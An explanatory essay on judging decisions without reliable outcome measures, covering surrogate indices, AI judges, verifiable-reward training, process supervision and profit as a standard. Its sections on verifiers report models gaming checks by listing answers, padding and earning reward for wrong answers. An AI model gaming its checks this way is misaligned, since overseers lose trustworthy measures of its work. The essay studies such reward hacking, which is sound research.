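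But a good prediction doesn't guarantee a better decision. Ben-Michael and Greiner (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, report a randomised trial in which judges received a risk score and a recommendation for some cases. The recommendations did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or with a large language model would have made them less accurate. The New York study tested a different algorithm and used a different measure, so the two results don't necessarily conflict. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of people in jail fixed and counted crimes, whereas Ben-Michael and Greiner counted wrong decisions of both kinds. The large gains in New York were also simulated, and when Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research on risk tools in courts, they concluded that the tools have so far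 had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### Outcomes that arrive late

Some outcomes come too late to be useful. Suppose the short cut has potholes that slowly damage the lorries, and the firm wants to know the effect on two years of repair bills before its next budget meeting. It could measure something that changes sooner, such as tyre wear in the first month. *Evaluating for the long term* calls this a proxy metric.

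The economist Susan Athey and colleagues proposed a way to combine several early measures into one prediction, which they called a surrogate index. The firm first takes old records of lorries for which it has both the first month's wear and the eventual repair bills, and fits a formula that predicts the bills from the wear. It then runs a one-month experiment, applies the formula to every lorry in it, and compares the average predictions for the two roads. If *S* stands for the early measures, *X* for facts about the lorry beforehand, and *Y* for the late outcome, the index is

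μ(*S*, *X*) = E[*Y* | *S*, *X*],

the average late outcome among lorries with the same early measures and background.

Suppose that in the old records each extra millimetre of wear in the first month was associated with $8,000 more in repairs over two years, and that lorries on the short cut show half a millimetre more wear than the others. The predicted extra repair cost is $4,000 a lorry. If each lorry makes 500 trips in the two years, that is $8 a trip, so the saving per trip falls from $40 to $32.

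*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) lists three assumptions on which the prediction depends. The experiment must assign treatments fairly, which randomising ensures. Comparability requires the relation between early measures and late outcomes to be the same in the old records as in the experiment, so the firm couldn't use records of diesel lorries to predict repairs on electric ones if the two wear differently. The key assumption, surrogacy, is that once we know the early measures and the background facts, knowing which road a lorry took would not improve our prediction of its repair bills.

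*Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) describes two ways surrogacy can fail. First, the short cut might do damage that doesn't show up in the early measures, such as salt water rusting the chassis. Second, something else might affect both the early and the late measures. For example, careful drivers wear their tyres less and also have fewer accidents, so the old records would exaggerate how much a lorry's repair bills depend on its tyres. At worst, the early measure improves while the late outcome gets worse, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox. A change to a website might bring more clicks this week but eventually drive customers away.

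Firms can check an index by waiting for the long-term outcome. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) compared an index with a company's actual revenue over 18 months. Using only the first month of data, the index gave estimates of the treatment's effect that were indistinguishable from those based on the full 18 months. A policy that maximised revenue in the first one to six months did no detectably better than the company's existing policy. The early data were therefore useful for predicting long-term revenue, but were a poor target to maximise.

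A test at Netflix gave less favorable results. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023) tested whether two weeks of data would lead to the same decisions as two months. If the company launched every change with a statistically significant benefit, the two-month results would also have justified 79% of the launches based on the index. But the index would have identified only 65% of the changes that the two-month results supported. The company would need about 53% more experiments to make up for the ones it missed, which might be worthwhile when each takes about a quarter of the time. The comparison treats two months as the long term, so it doesn't show whether either measure predicts what subscribers do after two years.

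### Choices the log doesn't settle

All of these methods need somebody to decide how far ahead to look. *Evaluating for the long term* defines a long-run effect as one after "some longer, context-specific time", and the choice of time can change the verdict. If the haulage firm sells its lorries after two years, it may stop counting repair bills then, although a gearbox that fails in the third year costs somebody just as much. Each horizon has its own correct average, and the firm can't work out which horizon to use from repair bills, however much data it has.

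How good a decision rule looks also depends on what it is compared with. O'Reilly's *Decision Analytic Thinking I*, a textbook chapter on judging predictive models, lists the choice of a baseline among its basic concepts. Always taking the short cut looks good compared with never taking it, because it saves an average of $40 a trip. But a program that takes it only on quiet days saves $88 on four days in five, an average of $70.40 a trip, so always taking it looks poor by comparison. Similarly, an algorithm that outperforms New York's judges might not outperform a short checklist, or the same judges with more time for each case.

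The choice of what to record is harder to check, because the data don't show what was left out. A court that scores judges on rearrests is partly measuring where the police patrol, since two people can commit the same offence and only one get caught. If the court doesn't record how jail affects defendants who would have come back to court anyway, a script that scores decisions from those records will count no harm from jailing them. A program trained to raise its score may also learn to exploit such gaps.

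Software could propose answers to all three questions, and might detect a missing column sooner than a busy manager would. But it would need a basis for its proposals other than the score it was using, because a log that records only dollars gives the same average whether or not anyone lives beside the road.

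## Can an AI judge take the place of a human one?

A judge needs no opinions when the rules of an activity completely define success. In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games of the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone where hardly any professional would have, which puzzled expert commentators. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. Nobody needed to decide whether the move was sensible to determine the winner. Lee resigned because he could see that he would lose, but if he had played on, a script could have counted the score.

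A strong program can win despite a weak move, so the win doesn't prove that move 37 was good. To test the move, strong programs could play thousands of games from that position, some with move 37 and some with the alternatives, and a script could compare the results. Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes* (2022), an essay by Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, reports that the program MuZero reached expert level at Go without any human games to learn from. People supplied only the standard, because they invented Go and decided what counts as winning. The haulage firm has no such rules for deciding how many households' sleep is worth $40.

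### Rewards that a script can check

Developers now train language models on mathematics and programming in a similar way, which they call reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. As Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) describe in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the model answers a question, and an automated check called a verifier compares the answer with a known solution or runs the model's code against a set of tests. An answer that passes earns a reward of 1, and any other answer earns 0. Training then makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. This has improved models' results in both subjects, and developers don't have to pay people to mark answers.

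Work can pass a check and still be flawed. A final answer can match the answer key because two mistakes cancelled out, and code can pass every test but fail on inputs the tests leave out. Suppose the haulage firm wants code that finds the shortest road between any two depots, and tests it on five pairs. Code that only lists the five right answers will pass. Moya and colleagues mention a real case in which models were supposed to infer a general rule from labelled examples, but often listed the label of each example instead. The verifier accepted this because it checked only the labels.

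Moya and colleagues call a wrong answer that passes an accepted error. If a model gives a correct answer with probability *p*(correct) and an accepted error with probability *p*(error), its average reward is

*p*(correct) + *p*(error).

Suppose training changes these from 0.60 and 0.10 to 0.55 and 0.30. The average reward rises from 0.70 to 0.85, although the model now gives fewer correct answers.

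The training record can't reveal this problem. The verifier would have given the same rewards if every accepted answer had been correct, so Moya and colleagues could prove that no program working from the record alone can distinguish the two cases. Marking more answers with the same verifier doesn't help, just as the haulage firm can't learn about noise from more trips. An audit, which checks whether a sample of the accepted answers is really correct, does help. In experiments that included a language model, Moya and colleagues used audits to correct the training, which reduced accepted errors and increased correct answers. The auditor doesn't have to be human, but it needs information that the verifier lacks. The firm could audit its code by trying it on depots that weren't in the tests.

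These proofs assume that the verifier never rejects a correct answer. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* that real verifiers reject some correct answers and accept some wrong ones.

Checks are usually less exact outside mathematics and code. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) built tasks with an exact verifier, then trained models against deliberately weakened versions of it. Models learned to satisfy lenient verifiers by padding. With one lenient verifier, the score it gave ended at 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. They measured this on only 96 test episodes, so the size of the fall is uncertain. They also describe verifiers in mathematics and code as exact, which seems to overstate the exactness of code verifiers, since a faulty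 program can easily pass an incomplete set of tests.

### How a language model judges a decision

Many decisions have no correct answer to check against. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) describes a hypothetical company whose AI companion is so convincing that testers become emotionally dependent on it. The company can expand as fast as possible, add limits and warnings, or turn the product into a medically supervised treatment. No set of tests can determine which option is correct, so the paper uses a language model as the judge.

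To use an AI model as a judge, an evaluator first writes down criteria. Ozturk Birim and colleagues chose four: whether the answer respects the constraints in the task, whether an experienced executive would agree with it, how well it is justified, and whether a manager could act on it. The evaluator then puts the criteria in a prompt and asks the model to score each answer, in this case from 1 to 5 on each criterion. Alternatively, the evaluator can show the model two answers and ask which is better. This removes the need to define what a score of 3 means, but the better answer may still be bad. Finally, people rate a sample of the same answers, and the evaluator checks how closely the model's verdicts match theirs before relying on it for the rest.

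Ozturk Birim and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro respond to 30 business scenarios and Claude Sonnet 4.5 judge the responses. Sixteen managers rated ten of the responses. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the managers' average scores, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. But the judge's scores were much lower, averaging 3.53 against the managers' 4.58, and were within one point of the managers' average only 57.5% of the time. A judge like this is more useful for ranking answers than for deciding whether an answer is good enough.

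Two managers' scores had an average correlation of only 0.16 with each other, so the judge seems to follow expert opinion far better than the experts follow one another. This comparison flatters the judge, because an average of 16 people is much less erratic than one person. If every pair of managers correlates at 0.158, then one manager's scores should correlate with the average of the other 15 at about

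0.158 × √15 / √(1 + 14 × 0.158) ≈ 0.34.

The AI judge still does better than that, but by less than the published comparison suggests. The managers also agree so little with each other that it's unclear how much the judge's agreement with them means.

AI judges have known biases. Ozturk Birim and colleagues warn that a model may give higher ratings to answers that resemble its own, and they avoided the most obvious form of this bias by using different models to answer and to judge. A model may also rate an answer higher because it is longer or comes first. An evaluator can test for these biases by swapping the order of two answers, or padding one with empty sentences, to see whether the verdict changes. Human judges also get tired, let their standards drift, and rate decisions differently when they know the outcome. A model's biases are easier to measure, because an evaluator can give it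 the same case a thousand times without its earlier answers affecting later ones.

### Learning the criteria from 80 ratings

Sometimes an evaluator doesn't know which criteria matter. For example, users may click "thumbs up" or "thumbs down" without giving a reason. *AutoMetrics* (Ryan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents software that works out criteria from such feedback. A language model first proposes 17 ways to judge the task, from single questions to detailed rubrics. The software adds candidates from a library of 48 existing metrics, keeps the 30 that look most relevant, and uses them to score examples that people have rated. It then uses regression to select the five metrics that best predict people's ratings and to give each a weight. A new answer's score is the weighted sum of those five metrics. In the three datasets where Ryan and colleagues varied the number of rated examples,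 performance levelled off at about 80 examples.

Kendall's τ measures how well a metric agrees with people. It is the share of all answer pairs that the metric and the people rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The table compares AutoMetrics with a plain AI judge that received the instructions written for the human raters.

| What people rated | Plain judge (Qwen3-32B) | AutoMetrics (Qwen3-32B) | Plain judge (GPT-4o-mini) | AutoMetrics (GPT-4o-mini) |
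|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified sentences | 0.294 | 0.316 | 0.272 | 0.321 |
| Chatbot answers | 0.334 | 0.342 | 0.259 | 0.324 |
| Product descriptions | 0.272 | 0.382 | 0.161 | 0.334 |
| Code suggestions | 0.025 | 0.145 | 0.069 | 0.160 |
| Travel plans | 0.276 | 0.365 | 0.199 | −0.034 |

AutoMetrics did better in nine of the ten comparisons, though some of the gaps are within the margin of error. On travel plans, the smallest dataset, it did no better than chance with GPT-4o-mini. Even the highest figure, 0.382, means the metric ranks only about 69% of pairs as people do, ignoring ties. That could be enough to show which of two systems is better over hundreds of answers, but it's a poor basis for judging a single answer.

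Ryan and colleagues consider human oversight essential, because a regression on so few examples can pick up chance patterns in the data. If the haulage managers happened to dislike several plans for Monday deliveries, the software might keep a metric that penalises Mondays, and somebody who knows the business should remove it. Ryan and colleagues also advise collecting ratings from the people whose opinions the evaluation should reflect. If managers supply all 80 ratings of the firm's route plans, the residents' opinions won't affect the weights.

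### What the judge can't see

An AI judge may also approve a decision because the report it reads leaves something out. In *AI Scientists Are Only as Good as Their Evidence*, Wang (2026) tested agents that assess whether a possible drug is worth pursuing. It takes years to learn whether such a decision turns out well, so Wang needed another way to judge it. Three versions of an agent used the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, but had access to different tools and data.

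For each drug, three AI judges scored the agents' reports from 0 to 10 on whether a sceptical chief scientific officer could act on them. Wang removed labels and sources and shuffled the reports to hide which agent wrote each one, although the simplest agent's looser format may still have identified it. Wang then multiplied each score by the share of known competing drugs that the agent had found. The averages in the table cover slightly different sets of reports, so multiplying the average score by the average share doesn't exactly give the average final score.

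| Agent | Judges' score | Share of competitors found | Adjusted score | Acceptable recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search only | 7.01 | 0.25 | 1.76 | 80% |
| With public databases and a set procedure | 6.96 | 0.38 | 2.57 | 89% |
| With a private database as well | 7.65 | 0.96 | 7.43 | 89% |

The judges gave similar scores to agents that missed most of the competitors and to one that found nearly all of them. They had a list of facts for detecting omissions, but Wang explains that the summaries they scored didn't include the full list of competitors.

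The adjusted scores probably exaggerate the value of the private database. Wang works for the company that owns it, and the list of competitors came largely from the same data, though experts checked it. Multiplying also treats every missing competitor as equally important, though many might not affect the decision. The study does show that a judge's scores can depend very little on how complete the evidence is. It doesn't show that more complete evidence led to better choices, because 89% of recommendations were acceptable with or without the private database.

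The haulage firm could have the same problem. If its program writes a report that recommends the short cut and doesn't mention the 300 households, an AI or human judge who reads only the report may find nothing wrong with it. Either would judge the recommendation better if they also had a map of the route.

### Agreement with people

Evaluators usually decide whether to trust an AI judge by checking whether it agrees with people. This check can't easily show that the judge is better than those people. Suppose the haulage managers all ignore lorry noise when they rate route plans. A judge that also ignores it will agree with them closely, while one that gives it proper weight will look inaccurate.

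In *Claim Automation using Large Language Model*, Mo, Quan and colleagues (2026) trained a model on past warranty claims to read a customer's complaint and its cause, then recommend a repair. People scored how well 200 recommendations matched the repairs recorded in the old claims, and counted 81.5% as good matches. Mo and colleagues then tested an AI judge by how well its scores correlated with these human scores (0.72). If mechanics had often replaced air conditioners that only needed more coolant, the model could get a perfect score by recommending the same wasteful repair, and the judge could get one by approving it. This may not matter to an insurer that only wants to speed up its existing practice, but the scores don't show that the practice is good.

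An AI judge that matches a group of people can still be better than asking one of them. If each of 15 managers makes the wrong call on 30% of plans, and their mistakes are independent, a majority vote will be wrong only about 5% of the time. A judge that reproduced the majority's verdicts would therefore be right more often than any manager in the group. But a majority vote doesn't correct mistakes that everyone shares, such as all 15 managers forgetting about the households.

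A better reply is that an evaluator can check the judge against what happens later instead of against people's opinions. Ryan and colleagues did something close to this with an agent that handles requests from airline customers. They fitted AutoMetrics to records of whether the agent had completed each task, without using human ratings, then used the resulting metrics to improve the agent. It completed 60% of 25 new tasks before the changes and 72% afterwards. Using the true record of success instead of the metrics gave 68%. With so few tasks, the difference between 72% and 68% means little, so the metrics seem to have been about as useful as the true record.

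The haulage firm could likewise have an AI judge rate each morning's routes and compare the ratings with the savings in its log. If the judge predicted savings better than the managers did, the firm would have a reason to prefer it that didn't depend on the managers' opinions. This test works only for outcomes that somebody records in time to be useful. Simulated businesses produce results quickly, but those results are usually measured in money, so passing the test there would show only that the judge could predict profits.

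### Judging the steps instead of the result

Stuhlmüller and Byun propose training AI systems by supervising the process, which means checking each step of the reasoning, rather than relying on outcomes. They worked at Ought, which was building an AI research assistant, and wanted to use AI for questions such as the effects of a policy over several decades, where outcomes come too late to learn from. They also argue that a system trained on outcomes will eventually learn to game whatever measure is used, and that this risk goes away if nobody needs to measure outcomes.

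Ought gives the example of an AI that advises a business. If a developer trained it on returns, it would learn to recommend whatever had looked good in hindsight. Under process supervision, it would learn to imitate decisions that looked good in advance to a human supervisor, who would have AI tools to help examine them. Decision analysts judge choices in a similar way. Engineers had similar grounds for trusting the James Webb Space Telescope before its launch, since they understood its parts and the plan for unfolding it, even though they hadn't watched many such telescopes succeed.

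This is practical only if the developer divides a long task into short steps that each make sense alone. Someone wondering whether to take iron supplements could search for studies, check whether the participants in each were like them and were given the supplements at random, discard the studies that fail either check, and combine the results of the rest. A person or another AI system could check any of these steps without waiting to see who gets ill.

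In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) tested ways of training models to solve primary-school mathematics problems. In one comparison, a model trained only on whether its final answers were right got 23.5% of answers wrong, and one trained to imitate worked solutions got 22.3% wrong. Their reasoning differed more. When the final answer was correct, the first model's reasoning still contained a mistake 19.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% for the second. A script that checked only final answers would have missed all of these mistakes. Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI found in 2023 that, on harder problems from mathematics competitions, feedback on individual steps also led to more correct final answers.

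Judging steps takes more understanding than judging answers. Uesato and colleagues used problems whose final answers were all whole numbers, so a script could check them. They had no reliable way to check the steps automatically, so they paid people to mark the first serious mistake in each solution. They discarded about 20% of these labels because the annotators disagreed too often or the problems were ambiguous. When they tested the model trained on answers, both raters found a mistake in 7.9% of its correctly answered problems, but at least one rater did in 31.7%. If people disagree this much about children's arithmetic, they will presumably find it harder to agree on the reasoning behind a drug trial or a merger.

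An AI judge might take over some of this work. Uesato and colleagues trained a model to predict whether a solution would reach the right answer, and found that its predictions matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than the final results. Using it to train another model reduced the share of correct answers with faulty reasoning from 12.4% to 5.5%, without anyone labelling individual steps. They caution that this may be specific to their set of problems. In simple arithmetic a wrong step usually leads to a wrong answer, so a model can learn about steps from answers. This may not work as well for business plans, which can succeed because of factors unrelated to their reasoning.

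Checking every step doesn't guarantee that the steps cover everything. A supervisor could check each of the routing program's calculations, find no error, and not notice that none of them takes into account who lives beside the road.

Supervising the process also limits a system to decisions that its supervisor can recognise as good. Stuhlmüller and Byun concede that in image recognition and language, systems trained on results have beaten systems built from understandable parts. A supervisor who approved only moves that experts already considered good would probably have rejected AlphaGo's move 37. In Go, a program restricted in this way would eventually lose games because of it, but when nobody can measure the outcome, a supervisor who rejects an unfamiliar option may never learn that it was good.

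## When does profit measure the value of a decision?

A business can try an unfamiliar option even if no supervisor or expert recognises it as good. If the haulage firm starts delivering at night and makes money, it can continue, but if it keeps losing money, it will eventually have to stop. Profit therefore seems to measure the value of a decision without a human evaluator, since a script could check the firm's bank account.

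### Survival without a judge

The economist Armen Alchian gave the classic version of this argument in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). He observed that firms with profits survive and firms with losses disappear, whatever reasoning or motives lay behind their decisions. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon only the travellers on that road will still be moving. They were lucky, though we might call them wise. An economist who knows which road has petrol can predict who will keep going, even if none of the travellers can.

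To survive, a firm only has to make a profit and do better than its actual rivals. It doesn't have to make the largest possible profit, so a surviving firm may have made many decisions that were worse than options nobody tried.

Long survival doesn't rule out luck either. Alchian borrowed an example from the French mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are level again. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. If the players left the game to their heirs, about a dozen would still be playing after a thousand years, with one family in each pair ahead the whole time. So before an evaluator credits a hundred-year-old firm with good judgement, she needs to know how many firms started out, and how large and risky their bets were.

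Alchian also thought that nobody can follow the instruction "maximise profit" under uncertainty. The short cut sometimes earns more than the usual road and sometimes less. The firm can choose the road with the higher average, but Alchian objected that an average ignores how widely the results are spread, which can decide whether a firm survives. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a later proof by Dutta and Radner that the rules most likely to keep a firm alive do not maximise its expected profit. Owners who want the highest expected dividends will leave only a limited reserve in the firm, and a bad enough run of losses will use it up. If the haulage firm keeps $1,000 and pays out everything above that, two jams in a row will ruin it, which will happen after only about 110 trips on average.

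Blume and Easley showed that inefficient firms can drive out efficient ones. Which firm is more profitable depends on prices, and prices change as some firms grow and others shrink.

Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* compares markets with the training of AI systems. If a business learned only whether it had gone bankrupt, it would get one bit of feedback about billions of decisions. It couldn't tell whether to blame the accountant, the location of its head office or a new law. Firms therefore use faster internal measures, such as the number of daily users. These give managers much more to learn from, but a firm that does well on a wrong measure for long enough may still go bankrupt.

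Gwern's examples include a 2018 DeepMind project in which AI agents learned to play capture the flag, a team video game. During matches, each agent learned from points it earned for things like taking flags. Between matches, a second process replaced agents that won less with altered copies of agents that won more. This process would therefore tend to replace an agent that earned many points but lost its matches.

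Firms can't copy themselves like this. When a successful company sets up a new one, the new company often lacks whatever made the first one work, so Gwern doubts that bankruptcy makes firms much better over time. Bankruptcy also tests whole firms rather than single decisions, and it only checks whether they lose money. A firm that earns $40 a trip by keeping 300 households awake can stay in business.

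### What a price contains

Profit is revenue minus costs, and both depend on people's judgements. Suppose a customer pays the haulage firm $30 to deliver a sofa. She must think the delivery is worth at least $30. The driver accepts $20 for the trip, so he would rather have the $20 than the time. If fuel costs $4, the firm makes $6. Profit combines valuations like these into one number, even though nobody formally evaluated the delivery.

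Profit leaves out part of a decision's value. If the customer would have paid up to $50 for a delivery that cost $24, the surplus is $50 − $24 = $26, but the firm's profit is only $6 of that. Still, if everyone involved chose the trade and knew what they were getting, and nobody else lost by it, a profit means the delivery was better than no delivery. But an evaluator often has to compare two ways of running a business, and the one with the higher profit may have the lower surplus.

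In the 1950s, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu worked out conditions under which this conflict doesn't arise. If the conditions hold, and every firm maximises profit while every buyer chooses what they most prefer from what they can afford, the result is Pareto efficient, meaning nobody could be made better off without making somebody else worse off.

One condition is competition, meaning that each firm is too small to affect prices. If the going price is $30 and the firm makes one more delivery, that delivery will go to a customer who was only just willing to pay $30. The firm's revenue from the delivery then equals what the delivery is worth to her, so the extra profit equals the extra surplus. Buyers must also be well informed. If the firm promises next-day delivery and takes four days, the price reflects the service customers expected, not the one they got. And the firm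 must compensate anyone else its decisions harm, but it doesn't compensate the residents on the short cut.

The last condition is that markets are complete, meaning that people can trade everything they care about, for every date and circumstance. A café might pay well for a contract that guarantees delivery even if the main road floods next winter. If there is no market for such contracts, profit gives a delivery firm no reason to prepare for the flood.

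No real economy meets all these conditions. Hussain (2012) describes a common objection to the efficiency argument for maximising profit, which is that the argument may apply to companies in an ideal market but has unclear implications for real ones. According to Rauterberg (2016), the philosopher Joseph Heath responds that managers should maximise shareholders' wealth if, and only if, doing so makes society as a whole more efficient. This seems sensible, but somebody or something must then check whether the conditions hold before relying on profit, and the profit figure doesn't show whether they do. Jones and Felps (2013) are more pessimistic, arguing in *Shareholder Wealth Maximization and Social Welfare* that making money for shareholders may have been a suitable aim for firms in an earlier era but no longer is.

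### When owners agree

Even a firm's owners may seem to want different things from it. Suppose the haulage firm has two equal owners, a retired woman who wants money now and a young man who is saving for a house. The firm can pay out $100,000 today or spend it on equipment that will bring in $115,000 in a year. We might expect her to want the payout and him to want the equipment.

The economist Irving Fisher showed in 1930 that they will agree if they can borrow and lend at the same interest rate. Suppose the rate is 10%.

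| | Firm pays out the money | Firm buys the equipment |
|---|---|---|
| Retired owner, to spend now | $50,000 | $52,273, borrowed against next year's $57,500 |
| Young owner, to spend in a year | $55,000, after lending out his $50,000 | $57,500 |

Both owners do better if the firm buys the equipment. If the equipment would bring in only $107,000, both would do better with the payout. The manager can therefore decide without knowing when either owner wants to spend, by checking whether next year's revenue, divided by 1.1, is more than $100,000. Economists call this Fisher separation, because it separates the firm's investments from its owners' plans for spending.

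If the retired owner can borrow only at 20%, she can raise just $47,917 against next year's money, so she will want the payout after all. *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (Hart and Zingales, 2017) mentions other reasons why owners might disagree. When a firm has some power over prices, a shareholder who also buys its products may prefer lower prices, even if that lowers profit. A shareholder who works for General Motors may want it to pay higher wages. If people can't insure against some risks, shareholders may disagree about which risks the firm should take.

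Fisher's result can explain why owners would all accept one financial standard, but it doesn't show that meeting the standard is good for anyone else.

### Higher profit, lower value

Profit can rise while value falls, even if no outsider is harmed and every customer knows exactly what they are buying. Suppose many small carriers take parcels to an island. Each parcel costs $2 to carry, including wages and an ordinary return on the carriers' money. If *P* is the price in dollars and *Q* is the number of parcels a week in thousands, demand is

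*P* = 10 − *Q*.

Competition pushes the price down to $2, and the islanders order 8,000 parcels a week. The most valuable parcel is worth almost $10 to the person who orders it and the least valuable is worth $2, so the islanders gain an average of $4 a parcel, or $32,000 a week.

The carriers then merge into one company, which can choose its price. Its profit is (*P* − 2)*Q*, or (8 − *Q*)*Q*, which is highest when *Q* = 4. So the company charges $6 and carries 4,000 parcels.

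| Per week | Competition | Monopoly |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $2 | $6 |
| Parcels | 8,000 | 4,000 |
| Profit | $0 | $16,000 |
| Islanders' gain | $32,000 | $8,000 |
| Total surplus | $32,000 | $24,000 |

The islanders lose $24,000. Of this, $16,000 goes to the company, and the other $8,000 is lost because the company no longer carries 4,000 parcels that were worth an average of $2 more than they cost. A script that scored the merger on profit would record a gain of $16,000, although total surplus fell by $8,000. Sellers can produce the same result without merging by agreeing on a price, whether people or AI agents make the agreement.

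If the company corrected this by carrying 5,000 parcels, it would have to lower the price to $5. Its profit would fall from $16,000 to $15,000, but total surplus would rise by $3,500.

A monopolist's profit can also rise for good reasons. If better ferries cut the cost of carrying a parcel from $2 to $1, the company's most profitable price would fall to $5.50. Its profit would rise to $20,250 a week and total surplus to about $30,400. Both the merger and the ferries increase profit, so an evaluator has to look at how a firm raised its profit to know whether it did any good. Alchian's process of selection would favor both changes, because both help the company survive.

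### Friedman's argument

The economist Milton Friedman gave a different reason for judging managers by profit. In *A Friedman doctrine* (1970), he argued that a corporate executive is an employee of the owners and should run the business as they wish. The owners usually want as much money as possible within the law and "ethical custom", but if they want something else, as the founders of a hospital do, the manager should pursue that instead. On Friedman's view, profit is the standard because the owners have chosen it, and the manager doesn't have to show that it measures everything of value.

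Suppose the haulage manager keeps the lorries off the short cut for the sake of the residents, and the owners would have wanted the $40 a trip. Friedman would say that she is spending their money on a cause they didn't choose, in effect taxing them and deciding how to spend the tax. In a democracy, those are jobs for elected governments, restrained by courts and legislatures, and nobody elected the manager. She also has no special knowledge of such causes, because running lorries hasn't taught her what a night's sleep is worth or how much of its cost her firm should bear. In his view, if the residents need protection, they should persuade their fellow citizens to pass a law.

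Friedman did not object to an individual proprietor giving up profit for a good cause, because the proprietor is spending his own money. He also accepted that a company may spend money on its town if this attracts good employees or reduces theft, though he thought calling such spending "social responsibility" was close to fraud. He defended profit-making only when businesses engaged in "open and free competition without deception or fraud", so the merged carriers can't easily use his argument to defend their profits.

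### Harms that are cheaper to avoid than repair

Hart and Zingales accept that managers should serve the shareholders, but deny that this means making the shares as valuable as possible. Some shareholders buy electric cars or free-range chicken because they care about more than money. Someone who would spend $100 of her own money to prevent $120 of pollution damage would presumably want a company she owns to do the same.

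Friedman's followers can reply that the company should make the money and let its shareholders spend it on good causes. Hart and Zingales agree when the cause is separate from the business, because if a company gives $40 to charity, the shareholders could have given the same $40 themselves. But the haulage firm can spare the residents $60 of harm by giving up $40 of profit. If it takes the short cut and pays out the $40, the shareholders can't use the money to undo a night of lost sleep for 300 households. Hart and Zingales give the example of Walmart selling high-capacity magazines of the kind used in mass killings. Shareholders who worry about such killings may do more good by stopping the sales than by donating the profits to gun control.

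In their model, a shareholder gives weight λ to harm that falls on others, where 0 means that she ignores it and 1 means that she counts it as fully as her own money. If a "dirty" option earns more than a "clean" one and causes damage *d*, she votes for the clean option when

λ > (dirty profit − clean profit) / *d*.

For the short cut, this is 40/60, so she votes against it if she counts a dollar of harm to the residents as more than about 67 cents of her own money. If the clean option cost $60 to prevent $60 of harm, λ would have to be more than 1 for her to vote for it, so nobody would. That case is like charity, and there Hart and Zingales reach the same conclusion as Friedman.

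Takeovers can push a company towards the dirty option even if most of its shareholders would vote against it. Suppose a company is worth $100 million if it stays clean and $150 million if it turns dirty. A bidder who cares only about money offers to buy shares at a price that values the company at $120 million, and says that if he gains control he will buy the remaining shares at a $110 million valuation. Each small shareholder knows that her own decision almost certainly won't determine the outcome, so she doesn't feel responsible for it and takes the higher price. A bidder with a conscience can't easily reverse the change, because he would have to pay $150 million for a company that would be worth $100 million once he cleaned it up. Hart and Zingales call this shift towards the dirty option "amoral drift". They add that American law and companies' own defences now make such bids difficult,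 so the drift may be weaker than it was.

Hart and Zingales's remedy is to let shareholders vote on company policy. Chicago Booth's *Why Companies Shouldn't Maximize Only Profits* explains that this also addresses the worry that managers will use a social aim as cover for their own interests, since managers no longer choose the aim. Their later paper, *The New Corporate Governance*, reports that shareholders have become much more active on environmental and social questions, and sometimes press companies to do things that may lower the companies' market value.

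Friedman had already objected that such campaigns let some shareholders make others pay for causes they didn't support. A vote doesn't remove this objection, because the outvoted shareholders still lose money. But the majority also loses something if the company ignores its wishes and causes harm that most owners would pay to avoid. It's hard to see why the minority's wish for money should always take priority. Friedman's own principle, that managers should follow the owners' desires, seems to support Hart and Zingales here.

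A vote still measures only what the owners want. The residents on the short cut have no votes unless they own shares. If most shareholders have a λ of 0.5, they will vote for the short cut, even though it does $20 more harm than good on every trip. Friedman would leave it to the government to protect the residents, but Hart and Zingales doubt that governments are efficient enough to deal with every such case.

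### Whose dollars

Suppose the island's parcel company learns the most each islander would pay for each parcel, and charges that amount. It will carry 8,000 parcels again, because it now makes money on every parcel worth more than $2. Its profit will be $32,000 a week, which equals the total surplus, so the islanders will gain nothing from the service.

Surplus counts every dollar equally, no matter who has it, and richer people can offer more. Suppose the haulage firm has room for one more delivery. A man who earns $100,000 a year will pay $200 for it to bring his garden furniture. A woman who earns $20,000 will pay at most $80 for it to bring her child's bed. The two deliveries cost the same, so the furniture brings in more profit and more surplus, even though the woman may well need the delivery more.

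Economists often assume that an extra dollar is worth half as much to someone with twice the income. On that assumption, the man's $200 means as much to him as $40 would to the woman, so the bed is worth twice as much to her as the furniture is to him. A script could apply this formula, but the firm's sales records don't show whether it is right. Choosing it requires a judgement about how to compare one person's gain with another's. In *Distributive Justice and Desirable Ends of Economic Activity*, Arrow treated an efficient use of resources and an equal distribution of income as separate goals, and thought that economists had neglected the second.

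### Profit before the business ends

Even as a count of money, profit depends partly on forecasts. Suppose a firm buys a lorry for $120,000, and the lorry earns $15,000 a year after wages, fuel and repairs. Accountants spread the purchase price over the lorry's expected life. If they expect it to last ten years, they charge $12,000 a year and report an annual profit of $3,000. If they expect six years, they charge $20,000 and report a loss of $5,000. The firm has the same cash in the bank either way, and in the first year it can't yet know which figure will prove closer to the truth.

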